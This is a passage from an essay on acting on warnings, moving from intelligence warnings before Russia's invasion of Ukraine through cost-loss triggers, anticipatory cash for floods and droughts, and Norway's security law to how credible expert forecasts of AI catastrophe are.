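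Releasing intelligence about Russia's plans did not deter Putin from invading Ukraine. Lomas argues that leaks alone could never have stopped him, and Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight Russia. Telling an opponent that you know his plan may stop him if he depends on surprise, but Russia had hardly hidden its army. The releases may have delayed the attack or deprived Russia of a pretext, but nobody can establish either without Russian records.

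The public campaign may have done some harm in Kyiv because it frightened investors while Zelenskyy was trying to keep the economy running. The private briefings also failed to change Ukraine's main assumption about where the attack would come. Its commanders thought the ground north of Kyiv was unsuitable for an offensive and that the Russian troops there were a diversion. When the war began, Russian forces outnumbered Ukrainian forces in that area by 12 to 1.

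Predicted dates that proved wrong also fed doubts about the warnings. Officials thought an attack on 20 January was likely. Biden told allies it could come on 16 February, and other sources expected it before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February. Each date passed without an attack, and critics mocked the warnings. Kahl later said that the Americans and British had been "a little more courageous" than his own service, but that they had been wrong about the timing before. Experiments on false alarms suggest that such doubts are normal, but in this case they grew during the last days when Ukraine could still prepare.

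Estonia's foreign intelligence service warned of an attack on Ukraine without predicting the day. Its 2022 annual report said that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision. This was correct, and a day without an attack would not have disproved it. A service can also give probabilities for more than one date. Suppose it says that the chance of invasion is 10 per cent by 16 February and 60 per cent by the end of March. If Russia has not invaded by the 16th, the chance of an invasion by the end of March falls only to about 56 per cent (0.5 / 0.9). The service can publish that figure in advance, so that decision makers know that a quiet 16 February is hardly any evidence against the warning.

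### Two theories of successful warning

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl argues for tactical warning by comparing intelligence failures with successes. According to a summary by START, an American research consortium on terrorism, he finds that precise intelligence matters more than imagination or better analysis, but that decision makers must also be willing to listen. The Battle of Midway in June 1942 was a success, unlike Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers could tell Admiral Chester Nimitz where and roughly when Japan would strike, and he trusted them enough to send his carriers. In HSToday, Dahl writes that he thinks the general warnings of the 11 September 2001 attacks and COVID-19 were too vague for leaders to know where and how to act.

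Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Warning about War*, treat warning as an attempt to persuade. They studied how three governments and three international organisations responded to warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Their chapter *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* distinguishes three kinds of claim in a warning. In Burns's case, a knowledge claim would be that Russia planned to land at Hostomel. A relevance claim would be that losing the airport could mean losing the capital and the government. An action claim would be that Ukraine should block the runway and move troops there.

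Because a listener can accept one of these claims and reject another, Meyer and his co-authors measure a warning's success in stages, by whether it wins attention, changes attitudes or mobilises people to act. In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) says that scholars tend to overestimate how many clear warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to persuade. This work challenges the common story in which wise experts warn and foolish leaders ignore them. The most effective warners usually had a good record and some personal trust with the decision maker. They understood her agenda, broadly shared her political outlook and were willing to take professional risks.

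Both theories fit Ukraine in some respects. Washington had specific intelligence and receptive leaders, and it acted on the warning, as Dahl would expect, though The Cipher Brief argues that its response was less urgent than the warning warranted. The French changed their minds on the last evening, after receiving intelligence from allies, which also suggests that specific intelligence matters. But Kyiv received a warning about Hostomel six weeks ahead, and Russia still achieved tactical surprise there. Dahl's theory can account for this because Ukraine's leaders were not receptive, but it doesn't answer the most important question, which is how a warner can make an unreceptive leader listen.

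Meyer advises warners to find out which past case a leader has in mind and explain how the new one differs. Ukrainian commanders were thinking of the war in the Donbas that had begun in 2014. An effective briefing would have started there and shown which Russian units had no reason to be present if the Donbas was the target. The case for action, which Meyer's account also highlights, was weak. The Americans were asking Zelenskyy to believe in a catastrophe while telling him that they would not fight to prevent it, and public preparations would cost his country billions.

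The persuasion account is hard to test because it lists so many influences that it can explain almost any result afterwards. If Zelenskyy had believed Burns, one could cite Burns's rank and the quality of the evidence. In a fair test, researchers would rate each listener's trust, outlook and assumptions beforehand, predict who would be persuaded, and ask for estimates before and after each briefing. Nobody seems to have done this for Ukraine. In practice the theories are largely compatible, because Dahl describes what a service should collect and Meyer describes what it should do with that information.

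### When persuasion becomes advocacy

Some intelligence professionals think an agency should not try to persuade anyone. Its value to a minister depends on her belief that it has no stake in her decision. Once officers have spent months arguing that an invasion is coming, they will find it harder to lower their estimate, and they may be tempted to leave out doubts, as the British government's dossier on Iraq did. Officers also don't know everything the minister must consider. Burns was better placed than Zelenskyy to judge the threat to Kyiv, but worse placed to judge the risk of a run on the currency. Decision makers already suspect advocacy. Meyer writes that they are trained to look for the interest behind a claim, and that warnings usually come with a request for money.

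The opposite view is that experts who issue a warning must also make it convincing. The National Intelligence University lists "explicit warning" as one of the four functions of warning intelligence, and defines it as purposeful and persuasive communication to people with the authority and responsibility to act. Some experts held back during COVID-19. Meyer reports that the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse was satisfied to be "heard and understood". Another British scientist, Jonathan Ball, wondered afterwards whether he and his colleagues should have gone on television and told people to be "petrified".

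An agency should try to persuade a minister who doubts its warning, provided it does not distort the forecast or the evidence. It should make sure she understands the forecast, even if that takes three meetings and a blunt headline. It may tell her that her assumption about the neighbouring country's ruler is wrong and show her why. It should not raise a 30 per cent estimate to 60 because she was not persuaded by the lower figure, or leave out an informant who disagrees. One check is whether the agency works as hard to report a falling risk as a rising one. If it asks for an urgent meeting when its estimate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, it should also ask for one when the estimate falls back to 10.

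Recommending action is harder to reconcile with neutrality. Meyer wants warnings to include recommendations, ideally a range of options, and thinks Imperial College's COVID-19 model was influential partly because it showed how deaths might develop under different policies. Showing the probable results of each option is a good compromise, because it informs the minister and leaves the choice to her. She may dislike every option, and one that seems politically impossible can damage the warner's credibility. British officials at first thought a lockdown inconceivable, so they did not examine it in depth. The agency should include such an option anyway and acknowledge that it may look unacceptable today.

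If leaders listen most to people who share their outlook, as Meyer found, they will hear least from those most likely to notice what that outlook misses. An agency can choose a messenger who shares its leaders' outlook to deliver an unwelcome warning, but it shouldn't choose its analysts on that basis.

### Allies who read the same evidence differently

An alliance has to persuade many governments at once. Ikani (2026), in *Heed the warning*, examines how NATO handled the fall of Kabul in 2021, the invasion of Ukraine and the coup in Niger in July 2023. She concludes that NATO's decisive failure in all three cases was not turning its members' different views into a consensus it could act on.

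Consensus was not always necessary, since Britain could send missiles to Ukraine without Germany agreeing with its forecast. Allies also disagree about policy as well as intelligence. After the coup in Niger, France refused to recognise the new rulers, while the United States waited until October to call the takeover a coup, and better forecasts would not have removed that difference. But Ikani's diagnosis seems right for joint decisions such as sanctions or evacuations, where one doubtful member can delay all the others.

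Ikani proposes four remedies: quick reviews after each crisis, regular "divergence drills", contingency packages prepared in advance, and more use of red teams. The drills are the most original. In one possible version, each ally's analysts would receive the same file on an imaginary crisis and write down a probability before any discussion. If the French analysts said 20 per cent and the British 80, they would look for the assumption that separated them, because averaging the figures to 50 would hide the disagreement. In 2022 they would probably have found that they disagreed about what Putin thought Russia would lose by invading Ukraine, and could have asked their intelligence services to collect evidence on it.

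Contingency packages may do more good, because allies can prepare one without agreeing on the forecast. A government that puts the chance of war at 20 per cent and one that puts it at 80 per cent can both see reason to draft sanctions. Ikani's proposals have not been tested together, and NATO would have to run the drills for several years to learn whether they shorten real disputes.

### Choices for the person who warns

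Suppose the small country's analysts now put the chance of invasion at 40 per cent, and their minister thinks it is 10. They first have to decide whom to tell. Wirtz recalls that before Pearl Harbor, officials in Washington and Hawaii seemed to assume that somebody else had understood the danger and would respond. He wants intelligence services and officials to agree in advance on who will receive a warning and who will act on it. The analysts should go first to the defence minister, who can move the army, and soon after to the finance minister, who will otherwise bring up the risk of panic at the first cabinet meeting. They should brief both before anything appears in a newspaper.

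Analysts warning a minister that a neighbouring country may invade should choose evidence that would look different if the country were bluffing. One report of blood supplies may persuade her more than forty photographs of tanks, because a country that was bluffing could deploy tanks too. If the best source is too sensitive to describe, the analysts can tell her what they expect to see next and let her own military staff check. They should also know what kinds of evidence she trusts. Meyer notes that some leaders trust secret human sources most, while others prefer indicators and statistical models.

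The best messenger is often someone the minister already trusts who has no obvious reason to exaggerate. If a general who has told her for years that a neighbouring country is bluffing changes his mind, he will be more convincing than an analyst who warns of an attack every spring. For the same reason, a French warning in January 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine might have persuaded the German government more than another American one. Analysts should let the messenger read the evidence and reach their own view, rather than provide a script.

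Finally, the analysts must choose what to ask the minister to do. A precaution is worth taking when the chance of the harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If moving aircraft away from the main air base costs 2 million and would save 40 million in an invasion, the minister should do it at any probability of invasion above 5 per cent. Calling up all the reserves might cost 300 million and save 600 million, which makes sense only above 50 per cent. The minister puts the probability at 10 per cent and the analysts put it at 40 per cent, so on either estimate she should move the aircraft but not yet call up all the reserves. The analysts can therefore ask her to move the aircraft quietly that week, without first persuading her about the neighbour's intentions.

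## How to settle triggers, money and powers in advance

A minister who waits until a crisis to consider moving military aircraft has only days to weigh the warning, the cost and the politics. She could settle most of this in a quiet month by agreeing on a trigger, which is a measurable condition, set in advance, for starting an agreed action. For example, the cabinet could decide in January that the air force will disperse its aircraft whenever analysts put the chance of invasion above 5 per cent. If their estimate passes 5 per cent in March, the air force can act without another cabinet debate.

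### The cost-loss rule

The minister's 5 per cent threshold for moving her aircraft comes from what meteorologists call the cost-loss rule: act when

p > C / L

where p is the probability of the harm, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avoid. Suppose a flood precaution costs 1 million and would avoid 20 million in damage. The threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. The table shows what an agency can expect, on average, from taking this precaution ten times at different forecast probabilities.

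| Chance of flood when the agency acts | Cost | Loss avoided | Net gain | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 million | 10 million | 0 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 10 million | 20 million | 10 million | 9 |
| 20% | 10 million | 40 million | 30 million | 8 |
| 50% | 10 million | 100 million | 90 million | 5 |

At 20 per cent, eight of the ten activations are false alarms, yet the agency avoids losses worth four times what it spends. An auditor who counted only false alarms would call this a failure. The agency shouldn't wait for a 50 per cent forecast, because it gives up an expected gain of 3 million each time it ignores a 20 per cent one. A trigger above 5 per cent makes sense mainly when the agency can fund only a few activations a year and has to save them for the highest-risk forecasts.

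The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable. If floods follow just 4 per cent of the forecasts that put the chance at 20 per cent, ten activations will cost 10 million and avoid, on average, 8 million in losses. An agency therefore needs a record of how its forecasts scored against actual outcomes before it ties money to them.

Lost trust also raises the threshold for acting. If only half of the people warned respond, the precaution avoids losses of 10 million instead of 20 million, and the threshold doubles to 10 per cent. A forecast of 7 per cent then no longer justifies action. This assumes that the agency still pays the full million, as it would for buses and shelters that are half empty. Since false alarms can reduce the response to later warnings, the agency should include some of that future loss in C.

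Many agencies will help after the flood anyway, so they have to compare early help with late help. Suppose aid after the flood also costs 1 million and avoids 17 million of the 20 million in damage. Waiting then gains 16 million if there is a flood and costs nothing if there isn't. Acting early is better only when

20p − 1 > 16p

which means p > 25 per cent. The threshold has risen from 5 per cent to 25 because late help is nearly as good. To set a trigger, an agency therefore has to find out how much better it is to help early.

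### Somalia in 2011 and 2017

In August 2010, forecasters at FEWS NET, a US-funded famine warning network, began to warn that poor rains would cause severe hunger in Somalia. More warnings followed for months, but large-scale aid came only after the United Nations declared a famine on 20 July 2011. Researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people had died, roughly half of them children under five.

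Donors had in effect used the famine declaration as their trigger. The international definition of famine requires at least two deaths a day from hunger and disease for every 10,000 people, along with extreme food shortages and widespread malnutrition. Anyone who waits for a declaration therefore acts only after people have started dying in large numbers.

Forecasters warned of another possible famine in January 2017. This time donors paid within weeks, and by midyear aid agencies were reaching about three million people a month. There was no famine, although one study estimated about 45,000 extra deaths in 2017 and 2018.

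Faster funding explains only part of the difference. In 2011 the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had expelled many aid agencies, and American anti-terrorism law made others afraid to work there. By 2017 the group held less territory, and agencies could send money to mobile phones. Donors also remembered 2011, which helped in 2017 but can't be relied on in the next drought.

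### Cash before a flood

In anticipatory action, an aid agency chooses a forecast, a trigger and a plan before the danger appears, and a donor commits the money. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead*, a history of the practice, traces it to repeated failures to act on warnings in time.

The World Food Programme (WFP) used a trigger set in advance to respond to flooding along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020, with money from a United Nations emergency fund. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes the trigger's two stages. The first required a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50 per cent chance that the river would exceed a one-in-five-year level for three days in a row. Forecasts met this condition on 4 July, and staff began telephoning households to check their details. The second required a five-day forecast of water 0.85 metres above the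 government's danger level. Forecasts met this condition on 11 July.

From 14 July the WFP sent 23,434 poor households 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks' food. The money arrived on average seven days before the local flood peak. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same fund reached people 100 days after the peak.

The WFP paid through a single mobile money company, bKash, so households without a working bKash account received nothing. Pople and colleagues compared 6,803 households on the payment list with 2,235 that the WFP had excluded for this reason, and interviewed them by phone 10 to 12 weeks later. The WFP did not choose recipients at random, but the figures for households sent cash allow for small differences between the groups.

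| Outcome | Not sent cash | Sent cash |
|---|---|---|
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood* | 29% | 11% |
| Took any precaution before the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the interview | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

*From a smaller survey five months after the flood, which relied on memory.

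Five months after the flood, adults in households that had been sent cash were still eating better, but the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared.

The two groups had similar families, housing and phone use, but the people sent cash had slightly more schooling, and Pople and colleagues had no data on income or wealth before the flood. They also can't tell how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the warning it conveyed. Only 60 per cent of the comparison group recalled any early warning, so people may have taken an unexpected payment in July as a sign that a flood was coming. The largest limitation is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show how much worse the same payment would have been in August.

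### Early cash against later cash

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison in a randomised trial. The trial assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive payments either around the time of a flood or later. Within each country, households received the same amount regardless of timing, $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. The later payments came about six weeks after the flood's peak in Nepal and one month after it in Bangladesh, where a third group waited two months.

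Before the later groups were paid, households that had received cash early scored 2.4 per cent higher on a measure of diet and relied 6.8 per cent less on coping strategies such as skipping meals. They were also less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. In Bangladesh they had borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more. Most of these differences disappeared once the later groups were paid, and in Nepal none remained six months after the later payment.

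Christian and colleagues call this a pure gain, because early recipients were better off at first and no worse off afterwards. In *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, a review for the aid agency Mercy Corps, Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) think the total gain may be "modest at best". Both descriptions fit the results. A month with more food and less distress matters to a poor family, even if nobody can detect a benefit the following spring.

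The trial may understate the value of acting early. Its "late" cash arrived unusually quickly, since aid after floods often takes two or three months. In Nepal, the "early" cash began to arrive two days after the flood peaked, too late to pay for moving animals or storing food beforehand. But because the WFP chose all the recipients before the flood, the trial doesn't measure the main cost of relying on a forecast, which is the money an agency could have saved by waiting to see whose homes had flooded.

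In the earlier example, where late help was nearly as good as early help, the threshold was 25 per cent. Pople and colleagues point out that cash benefits poor families even if no flood comes. This lowers the threshold for cash, but not for sandbags, which are useful only in a flood. If a payment of 1 million still does 600,000 worth of good in a dry year, the threshold falls to about 12 per cent.

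Early help has a stronger advantage when people could lose something they can't replace. A herder who gets cash before a hard winter can buy hay for her animals, whereas cash in spring comes after they may have died. Evaluations from four other countries give this idea some support.

| Place and danger | Where early cash helped | Where it made no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mongolia, extreme winter | Herd size and investment among people with smaller herds | All herders taken together |
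| North-east Nigeria, floods | Precautions and productive investment, compared with later cash | Spending on food and other goods |
| Niger, drought | Food security, compared with traditional aid | Livelihoods |
| Somalia, drought | Food for a time, savings and crop losses | Deaths of livestock |

The Mongolian result comes from a survey of herders about seven months after the winter, reported in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters* (Mogge, Roeckert and Kraehnert, 2025). The gains among poorer herders were large, but a benefit in one group is weaker evidence than a benefit in the whole sample. In Nigeria, Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues randomly assigned 1,450 households to receive cash early or later (*Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience*, 2023). Households paid early prepared more, but nobody has yet measured whether this left them better off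 years later.

*The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) studies large payments in Niger that were triggered by satellite data before the season when food runs short. *Does Anticipatory Cash Transfers Help?* (Niazi, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,635 households in Somalia, without random assignment. It found that the gains in food consumption faded, while the improvement in savings lasted.

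Whether an agency pays in one sum or in instalments also matters. Humphrey and Kurtz describe another Somali study, in which households received either $210 at once or $70 a month for three months. Both helped people eat, but only the single payment significantly reduced livestock losses in the short term, probably because fodder and veterinary care require a large sum up front. An agency should therefore work out what the precaution it wants to fund costs before it sets the payment.

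A trigger can release money on time, but some people will still have no good precaution to take. During the 2021 drought in the Horn of Africa, Somali herders knew the forecasts, but many hesitated to sell animals or move. If they sold early and the rains improved, they would have taken a loss for nothing. If they moved, they might meet armed groups, and timely money would not have given them a safe place to take the herd.

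### Why conflict is harder

Governments also have early-warning systems for war, but they have no equivalent of a river gauge to show when one is coming. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues at New York University and partner organisations write that even good systems rarely lead to timely political action. They blame unclear triggers, ambiguous mandates, agencies that work separately, and officials who want more certainty and are busy with existing crises. Their remedies include clear thresholds, response procedures shared between agencies, and flexible multi-year funding.

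These are sensible proposals, but three things that make flood triggers work are often missing when the threat is political violence. First, a water level is hard to dispute, while governments can argue about whether a militia's movements are a threat. Second, an aid agency knows it can pay households before a flood, but the right response to a possible coup might be a mediator, sanctions or troops, and the wrong one could make violence more likely. Third, the source of the threat may be able to block the response, because a government accused of preparing violence may sit on the council that has to approve it.

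Herbert Wulf and Tobias Debiel examined the last problem in *Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanisms* (2009), which compares regional organisations in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. They found that the organisations had made more progress in gathering warnings than in responding to them, largely because member states guard their sovereignty. The East African bloc IGAD built its system around cattle raids and cross-border clashes between herders. Governments could cooperate on these more easily than on one another's civil wars.

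The members of ECOWAS, West Africa's regional bloc, agreed in 1999 on a procedure for intervening when someone overthrows or tries to overthrow an elected government. When Yahya Jammeh lost the Gambian election in December 2016 and refused to leave office, ECOWAS threatened force, and its troops crossed the border in January 2017. Jammeh left within days. After the coup in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS threatened force again if the new rulers did not restore the president within a week. The deadline passed and ECOWAS sent no troops. It had the same written powers both times, but Niger is far larger than the Gambia, its army backed the coup, and neighbouring military governments promised to defend it. An organisation should announce a trigger only if its members would be willing to carry out the response even against a strong opponent.

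Monnier and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict. If that is right, governments should act even when the probability of conflict is very low. But any such estimate depends on how often prevention succeeds, and the evidence on that is much weaker than the evidence on giving people cash before floods.

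### A power waiting to be used

When a response depends on legal powers rather than money, a government needs those powers in place before a particular case arises. In 2021 Norway blocked Rolls-Royce's sale of Bergen Engines to the Russian-controlled group TMH. Bergen Engines had supplied the motors for the Norwegian intelligence ship *Marjata* and still maintained them. According to the International Bar Association's *Norway blocks first transaction on national security grounds*, the government feared that the company's technology and know-how would strengthen Russia's armed forces.

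In a review for the CIA, Proctor credits strategic warning with producing the law that let Norway block the sale of Bergen Engines. According to the Norwegian government's *Government blocks sale of Bergen Engines*, ministers relied on Section 2-5 of the Security Act of 2018, which lets them stop activity that threatens national security. Without it, they would have had to pass a law in the middle of a commercial deal. But warnings about hostile acquisitions may explain only part of the Act, which was a general overhaul of Norwegian security law.

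Having the power did not ensure that anyone would use it promptly. Rolls-Royce told the foreign ministry's export control division about the possible sale in December 2020, according to NewsInEnglish.no. Public calls to stop it began in early February, when the newspaper *Bergens Tidende* reported the sale. The National Security Authority did not tell Rolls-Royce to pause the process until 10 March, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Justice and Public Security's *NSM notifies Rolls-Royce that it is considering blocking the sale* (2021). The justice minister said the government had been looking into the matter for months. Winge's *Chain of negligence* (2023) examines the coordination problems behind the case.

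The most useful early notice came from the seller, in an email to an office that dealt with exports. Norwegian law required buyers to notify the authorities only about companies the government had already placed under the Act, and Bergen Engines was not one of them. A better arrangement would have named the officials who had to see any such email and given them a deadline, perhaps five working days, to decide whether to pause the sale.

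*The Norwegian government implements unprecedented FDI measures*, by the law firm Thommessen, describes how ministers later used Section 2-5 again, to intervene in a property sale in the Arctic. This time the responsible ministry drew on assessments from the intelligence service, the police security service and the National Security Authority.

### How triggers fail

Institutions can choose the wrong indicator. Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, for the 2015–16 season. Drought left more than six million people short of food, but the insurer's model estimated too little damage for a payout. The model was based on a slow-maturing maize, but many farmers had switched to a faster-maturing variety that needed rain at different times. After a review, the insurer corrected the model and agreed to pay about $8 million, which arrived in early 2017,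 long after the harvest had failed. Asking farmers what they planted would have exposed the error before the season began.

The World Bank's pandemic insurance, launched in 2017, relied on indicators that took too long to appear. For Ebola, it would pay only if the disease killed at least 20 people in a second country. More than 2,000 people died in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the outbreak hardly spread abroad, so the insurance paid nothing. For COVID-19, it released about $196 million in April 2020, more than a month after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. Investors wanted conditions that nobody could dispute, and deaths are easier to verify than forecasts. A fund meant to stop an outbreak needs an earlier trigger, even if it sometimes pays for an outbreak that would have ended by itself.

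Politicians may also change a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. The European Union's budget rules set off a disciplinary procedure when a country's deficit exceeds 3 per cent of its economic output. France and Germany broke the limit, and in November 2003 the finance ministers voted to suspend the procedure against them. EU governments loosened the rules in 2005. Some economists thought the old rules were foolish, but smaller countries that had made painful cuts to comply had reason to think the rules were enforced less strictly against large ones.

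Malawi's insurer also changed its rules after the event, and was right to, so a ban on changes would be a mistake. Institutions can instead schedule a review of the rules after each season, when nobody yet knows who will gain from a new threshold. Leaders who want to override a trigger during a crisis should have to publish their reasons and the forecast they are setting aside.

Even if the trigger works, money can arrive late or fail to reach everyone. In Bangladesh in 2020, the WFP had a list of 40,000 households and contacted 38,000, but paid only 23,434. Using one payment company made the transfers fast but left out thousands of eligible families. Agencies can test their payment system in the dry season by sending a small payment to everyone on the list. If the forecast gives five days' notice and the test payment takes seven, they need an earlier trigger or a faster way to pay.

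### Acting too readily

A government that has suffered from ignoring one warning may overreact to the next. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died from a new swine influenza virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population. The pandemic never came, and officials halted the programme in December because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare paralysing illness. By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated.

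In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding in one step both to make the vaccine and to give it to people. Making it was a reasonable precaution even if an epidemic was unlikely, because production takes months. Vaccination could have waited for signs that the virus was spreading, and officials had not settled in advance what evidence would make them stop or reconsider. A separate trigger for vaccination would have had few drawbacks and would have spared several hundred people a serious illness.

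Under the cost-loss rule, a 1 per cent chance of an enormous loss can justify a great deal of spending, but only a hundredth of what a certainty would. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly argued instead that if there was a 1 per cent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to obtain a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were a certainty. An official who treats every grave possibility as certain has no way to choose between them, and will neglect the harm that the response itself can do, which in a preventive war is immense.

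John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied this kind of reasoning to American homeland security in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They calculated that the extra spending since 2001 would be worthwhile only if it stopped more than four attacks a day on the scale of the car bombing attempted in Times Square in 2010. The result depends heavily on the size of the attack, and preventing a single nuclear explosion would justify far more spending. The calculation is still useful because anyone defending the spending then has to say which attack it is meant to prevent and how likely that attack is.

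Responding to a warning can also increase the danger. The small country's threshold for calling up all the reserves was 50 per cent (300 million/600 million). Suppose the call-up also alarms the neighbour and adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a war that would cost 5 billion even with the reserves in place. The expected cost of acting then rises by 100 million, which raises the threshold to about 67 per cent (400/600). If the call-up would deter the neighbour, the threshold falls. Analysts should give the minister a separate estimate of this effect, because it may matter more than the cost of the call-up itself.

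The cabinet could therefore approve small, reversible steps at low probabilities and keep the dangerous one for a decision on the day:

| Chance of invasion | Agreed action | Who orders it | Money set aside | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Move aircraft away from the main base | Air force commander | 2 million | Below 3% for four weeks |
| 20% | Stock fuel and medical supplies, check reservists' addresses | Defence minister | 20 million | Below 10% for four weeks |
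| 50% | Cabinet meets within 12 hours to decide on calling up the reserves | Prime minister | 300 million, approved in advance by parliament | Cabinet reviews the decision every week |

Each of the first two steps ends at a lower probability than the one that starts it, so the air force doesn't move its aircraft back and forth whenever the estimate shifts by a point. The last trigger leads to a cabinet meeting rather than mobilisation, because ministers will need to judge how the neighbour would react. It is set below 67 per cent to give them time to do so.

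## How to make forecasts of AI risk credible

The small country's cabinet can tie its plans to a 5 or 50 per cent chance of invasion because its analysts can study past wars and watch the neighbour's army. Forecasters of AI risk have no past AI catastrophes to study. Much of what they know about the newest models comes from the companies that sell them, and those models have often improved faster than forecasters expected. A government that wants to act on such forecasts first has to find out who made them and what question the forecasters answered.

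### Who makes the forecasts

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth survey, which asked about catastrophes.

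In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI models surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 and then speed up AI research. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews the research for governments. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish assessments.

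| Source | Question | Method | Headline result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years? | Survey of a standing panel | By 2100, 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid | Nobody may ever be able to score it |
| Saeri and colleagues | Which AI risks are most severe over the next five years? | Three-round Delphi study | More than 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 risks | Volunteers rated their own specialities, with a broad definition of catastrophe |
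| AI Futures Project | When will AI automate coding and AI research? | Scenario, trends and judgment | Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace | Readers mistake one scenario for the whole forecast |
| Bengio and colleagues | What does the evidence show about AI's abilities and risks? | Review by over 100 experts | Progress to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate | The range is too wide to test |
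| Frontier developers | Does this model have dangerous abilities? | Mostly in-house tests | A risk level, such as "high" | The company gains or loses from the answer |

### What "more than 10 per cent" means

For each risk in the Delphi study, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The headline figure is the average number of points they gave this level for the five years to 2030, assuming that governments and companies do nothing new about AI risk. It was highest, at 21.5 per cent, for AI models with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. When experts assumed cost-effective precautions, that figure fell to 12 per cent, and only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 per cent.

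The average forecast can exceed 10 per cent even when most experts give a much lower figure. If eight experts say 2 per cent and two say 45, the average is 10.6. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most sharply about how much probability to assign to catastrophe.

Readers also can't combine the 18 risks without knowing how they are related. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but 10 per cent if the same conditions would set off all of them or none. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

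Self-selection may have raised the figures. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. Another 109 participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a long survey about its dangers. Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know well, so as few as 34 people rated some of them. People who choose to study a danger probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

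The wording of the questions matters at least as much. The Forecasting Research Institute cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would pass $100 billion. AI causes only part of these losses, but steady growth in fraud could count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study without resembling what most readers imagine. The answer format may also have raised the figures, since an expert who had no idea and spread her points evenly across the five levels would put 20 per cent on the top one. In 2023 the institute found that format had a far larger effect in a survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

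The forecasts of the institute's own panel provide a rough check on the Delphi figures. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, experts saw a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16 per cent chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), which is lower than the Delphi study's figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the Delphi study counted total harm, including political damage, while the panel considered a single event. But 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, and the Delphi experts were probably more worried to begin with.

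A minister could still learn from the study that specialists take a wide range of AI dangers seriously and expect precautions to help. But she shouldn't rely on the order of the top risks, because the five highest severity scores run only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

### The record on AI capability

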